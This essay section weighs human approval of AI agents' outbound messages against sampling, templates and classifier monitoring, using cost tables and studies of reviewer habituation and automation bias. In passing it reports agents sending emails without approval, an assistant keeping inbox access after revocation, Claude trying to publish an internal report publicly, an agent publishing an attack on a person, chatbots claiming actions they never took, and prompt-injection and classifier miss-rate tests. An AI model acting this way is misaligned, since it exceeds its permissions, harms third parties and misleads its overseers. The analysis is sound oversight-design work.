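Judging reversibility by what the principal can undo is practical because a company can test its own backups and cancellation tools, while it usually doesn't know what a stranger has spent or given up. The argument for considering what the counterparty can recover is fairness, since a company that counts only its own recovery can give its agent more freedom by leaving other people with the losses.

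| The agent's mistake | Can the principal recover? | Can others recover? |
|---|---|---|
| It overwrites a private draft | Yes, from a saved copy | Nobody else has lost anything |
| It sends a customer the same reminder twice | It can't unsend the second copy | Yes, the customer deletes it |
| It cancels a patient's appointment and restores it two hours later | Yes, the clinic's calendar is correct again | Not if the patient has already driven home |
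| It emails one customer the prices that others pay | No | The recipient has lost nothing, but the other customers can't make their prices secret again |

A test of what the principal can undo would set too strict a tier for the duplicate reminder and too lenient a tier for the appointment. Looking only at the recipient would be no better, because the spreadsheet harms the wholesaler and its other customers rather than the recipient.

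It makes more sense to consider each affected party's loss separately and base the tier on the serious loss that is hardest to repair. The reminder would get a low tier because nobody loses more than a few seconds. The appointment and the spreadsheet would both get a high tier, but to protect different people.

The principal can't know every recipient's circumstances, but it can plan for a typical one. A clinic knows that patients travel to appointments, and a wholesaler knows that buyers turn down other offers after receiving a quote. Quasi-option value applies to those people too. If a buyer lets a rival's $19 offer lapse because of the $12 quote, the wholesaler can withdraw its quote the next morning, but it can't restore the buyer's option to accept the rival's offer.

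## Should every outbound message need human approval?

If an unchecked message can make a buyer lose another supplier's offer, the simplest safeguard is to check every message. In the strictest form of this proposal, an agent may not send any outbound message until a person has seen and approved the final version. A general instruction such as "answer my email this week" wouldn't count as approval, and neither would a setting that releases messages if nobody objects within ten minutes.

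The amount of review work depends on what counts as an outbound message. Suppose that each day a furniture retailer's agent writes 240 emails, 10 public posts and 950 chat replies, and makes 4,800 web requests. Suppose also that a person needs 45 seconds to check a message and 10 seconds to check a web request.

| What needs approval | Approvals a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 240 | 3 hours |
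| Emails and public posts | 250 | Just over 3 hours |
| Emails, posts and chat replies | 1,200 | 15 hours |
| All of these and every web request | 6,000 | About 28 hours |

Only the last version would have stopped Harrow's search about Pell Dairy, but it would keep nearly four people busy all day checking one agent. A company that wants approval for messages will probably go no further than the third version, which requires 1,200 approvals.

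### What approval protects

Approval comes before the commit point, when a company can still stop a message completely. After that point, the company may not learn of a mistake until the recovery window has closed. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents since July 2025. Half took 70 days or more to be discovered, and a security control detected only 11. In 70 days, the wholesaler's customer could have accepted the $12 quote, received the goods and resold them.

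A reviewer may also know something the agent doesn't, for instance that the recipient complained yesterday or that prices go up on Monday. But reviewers can't foresee every consequence either. The team behind AI Village didn't predict how badly people would react to its agents' emails, so one of its members might well have approved the thank-you note to Rob Pike.

Approval also makes somebody responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator could say they hadn't read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before the agent published it, but this rule would have required them to read it. Some users already check an agent's messages to others but not the work it does for them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code do all his coding without asking for approval but reads each review it writes of another team's code before it goes out.

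That responsibility is fair only if the reviewer had a real chance to catch the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. An employee who approves a message every 45 seconds could be blamed for the $12 quote without having had time to open the price list.

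The person who approves also can't consent for everyone else. ChatGPT has an optional feature that can search a user's Apple Messages. Walsh, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), pointed out that those conversations include information about people other than the user who grants access.

### What approval costs

Someone whose assistant sends ten emails a day can check them all in less than eight minutes. That is little time to spend on keeping control of their correspondence, so asking before sending is a sensible default for personal assistants.

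The furniture retailer needs two full-time reviewers. At $25 an hour, 15 hours of review cost $375 a day, or about 31 cents a message. If 1% of the 1,200 messages contain a mistake and the reviewers catch half of those, the company pays $62.50 for each of the six mistakes it stops. That would be worth paying to stop a mistake like the $12 quote, which could cost $4,000, but not to stop a wrong closing time that most customers would forgive.

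Customers also have to wait. Two reviewers can together check 160 messages an hour, which is just enough if messages arrive evenly over a 7.5-hour day. If 300 arrive between noon and 1 p.m., 140 are still waiting at 1 p.m., and the last customer waits about 50 minutes. Live chat can't work with delays like that, because one conversation may need five or six replies. The agent would also have to stop answering at night unless someone reviewed messages overnight.

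Even if a person approves every message, an agent can save work by writing drafts. If an employee would need four minutes to write each message, all 1,200 would take 80 hours to write, compared with 15 to check. The retailer would lose instant replies but keep most of the saving in labour. This assumes that a reviewer can find a mistake in 45 seconds.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People tend to respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before the user installed it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list when installing an app.

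But people don't ignore every warning. For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. How people respond evidently depends a great deal on what a warning is about and how it appears.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If email review works similarly, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

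Seeing an AI system's answer can also make an expert less accurate. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An employee checking an agent's email is in a similar position, because the agent's draft is already on the screen.

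The most direct evidence on agents comes from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber took an earlier company figure, 93%, as a sign that many approvals were not real reviews. The rate alone can't show that, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users' 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude Code presents for approval is more informative. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a command that comes after dozens of others.

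Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews the agent's tool calls instead of the user. It blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

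| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The furniture retailer's reviewers would each reach their fiftieth message in less than 40 minutes.

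These figures probably exaggerate how badly people would review email. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and an ordinary email is much easier to read than a line of code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But some of the worst mistakes in email are hard to see. A reviewer who doesn't check the price list can't tell whether a quote should be $12 or $21.

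The approval screen could do part of that check. If it displayed "quoted price $12, list price $21" above the message, even a tired reviewer would probably stop. If it shows only the email and an "approve" button, the reviewer has to look up the right price 1,200 times a day.

### Monitoring instead of approving

Many experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

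Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, and argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters. It opposes requiring humans to approve every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The figures support this for coding, though they don't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented. The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance.

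Stepping in works much less well for messages than for code. A programmer who sees a bad edit can stop the agent and restore the file, but someone who sees a bad email in the sent folder is too late to stop it. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent could write and send several emails in that time. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before releasing it. They get no such chance to review an agent's email unless a company adds a delay or requires approval before sending.

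Anthropic's argument works well against requiring approval for every action, but is much weaker against requiring it for outbound messages. If only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a rule limited to those would interrupt its user eight times in 1,000 actions. A customer-service agent would need approval far more often, because most of its job is sending messages.

A company that requires approval also has to stop its staff from turning the requirement off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

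### When ChatGPT and Claude ask before sending

Claude can send email through a user's Gmail account. TechRadar reported that when Anthropic introduced this feature in August 2026, Claude asked for approval by default. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that tools for reading email start on "Always allow", while tools for writing or deleting email start on "Needs approval".

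Auto mode has since changed this for many users. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that in auto mode Claude can send an email without asking, unless an automated check flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. It also warns that the check can miss risky actions. People who want to approve each email can switch to manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

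ChatGPT has four permission levels for connected apps, set out in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

| Product and setting | What happens before it sends an email |
|---|---|
| Claude, outside auto mode | It asks, unless someone has changed the default |
| Claude, auto mode | It sends the email unless a check flags it or the organisation requires approval |
| ChatGPT, "Always ask" | It asks, and also asks before reading |
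| ChatGPT, "Allow read actions" | It asks, but can read without asking |
| ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" | It may ask or refuse if it rates the email as higher-risk |
| ChatGPT, "Allow all actions" | It sends the email without asking |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, so a prompt is likely but not guaranteed. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes one such prompt, which let the reporter read the exact email before clicking "Allow". When the reporter tried the same thing with Google's Gemini, it replied that it couldn't send messages directly. "Allow all actions" is available only for some individual apps or accounts, so a user can't choose it once for everything.

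Both companies also have rules for agents that work in the background or in groups. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT task can start when a new email arrives, but it pauses if an action needs approval, so a customer who writes at midnight may wait until morning for a reply. In Slack, Anthropic lets users choose whether to approve every result before Claude posts it or only those that look sensitive.

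These permissions apply to actions in the apps themselves, not to web searches. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its search queries, so it might send a detail from a user's inbox to a search engine without asking, even if the user has to approve every email. OpenAI's separate link check may catch some of these cases.

### Emails that users say they didn't approve

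The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said her AI assistant, Instinct, emailed someone for her without asking her first, though she described the email as innocuous. Vogel, who recounts the case, argues that permission to read an inbox shouldn't automatically include permission to send from it. According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), the assistant also kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. If so, requiring human approval for outbound messages could have stopped the unapproved email but not the continued access.

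In September 2026, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). The podcaster Katie Miller shared screenshots of the Reddit discussion in an X post that drew more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent anything. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

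Miller had held shares in xAI, which makes a rival chatbot, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* (2026). She said her posts about AI reflected her personal views, not financial motives. Her shares are a reason not to treat the number of views as support for the user's claim, though they don't make the claim false.

The screenshots seem to show ChatGPT describing what it had done, which is weak evidence because chatbots sometimes report actions they never took. A copy of the email in the Gmail account's sent folder, with its technical headers, would be much stronger evidence. Even if the email was real, ChatGPT would have got past an approval gate only if the user had "Always ask" on, because "Allow all actions" requires no approval.

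### Four cheaper rules on the same cases

The furniture retailer could have people check only some of its 1,200 messages. Suppose 10% go to new recipients, 75% fit an approved template, and a second model flags 5% for a person to read. The retailer could also have people check a random 5%.

| | New recipients only | Anything outside a template | Random 5% | Flagged by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
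| Messages a person reads each day | 120 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Review time | 1.5 hours | 3.75 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| A $12 quote to a regular customer | Goes out | Goes out if the agent fills in the price | 5% chance of a check | Held if the model can see the price list |
| Other customers' prices attached | Goes out if the customer is a regular | Held | 5% chance of a check | Probably held |
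| The accusation against Dana | Held if the agent has never written to her head office | Held | 5% chance of a check | Held if the model can see the delivery records |
| The thank-you note to Rob Pike | Held | Held | 5% chance of a check | Held if it has a rule on unsolicited email |
| Harrow's search about Pell Dairy, if the rule covers searches | Goes out, because the search engine is familiar | Held | 5% chance of a check | Held if the model knows what the agent has read |
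| Opening hours sent to a new customer | Held unnecessarily | Goes out | 5% chance of a delay | Goes out |

"Held" means only that a person sees the message before it goes out, and that person may still approve it.

Checking only messages to new recipients works well against misaddressed emails and attackers who want data sent to their own address. But it would leave regular customers unprotected, and they are often the ones who rely most on what a company tells them.

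Checking a random sample of messages is a good way to discover a mistake the agent repeats, but it is unlikely to stop a single bad message. If the agent sends the same wrong price to 50 customers in a day, a random sample of 60 messages has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer still has to recognise the mistake. Checking the sample after the messages have gone out avoids making customers wait, but some of the 50 may already have accepted the wrong price by then.

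A second model can read everything in seconds and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length. The classifier has also stopped outbound mistakes in practice. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

The classifier's results against deliberate attacks are good but harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, after which its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto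 mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

All of these tests used coding agents, although Trajectory Labs also gave them tasks in a web browser. Auto mode's classifier looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Publishing an internal report fits that description, but a wholesaler's agent is supposed to send quotes to outsiders, so the classifier may miss an ordinary-looking quote at the wrong price. A second model also needs the same facts as a human reviewer. Without the price list, neither can tell whether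 $12 or $21 is the right price. If the second model is a copy of the first, it may also repeat its mistakes.

For a business with this much traffic, approving every message would be a mistake. It would do better to send routine replies from templates that take prices and dates from its own records, and to have a second model read everything else. A person would approve the messages that the model flags, along with unusual quotes, public posts and untemplated messages to new recipients. If that comes to 60 messages a day, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each, with the price list and the customer's history open, and finish in five hours. Checking all 1,200 messages for 45 seconds each would take 15 hours.
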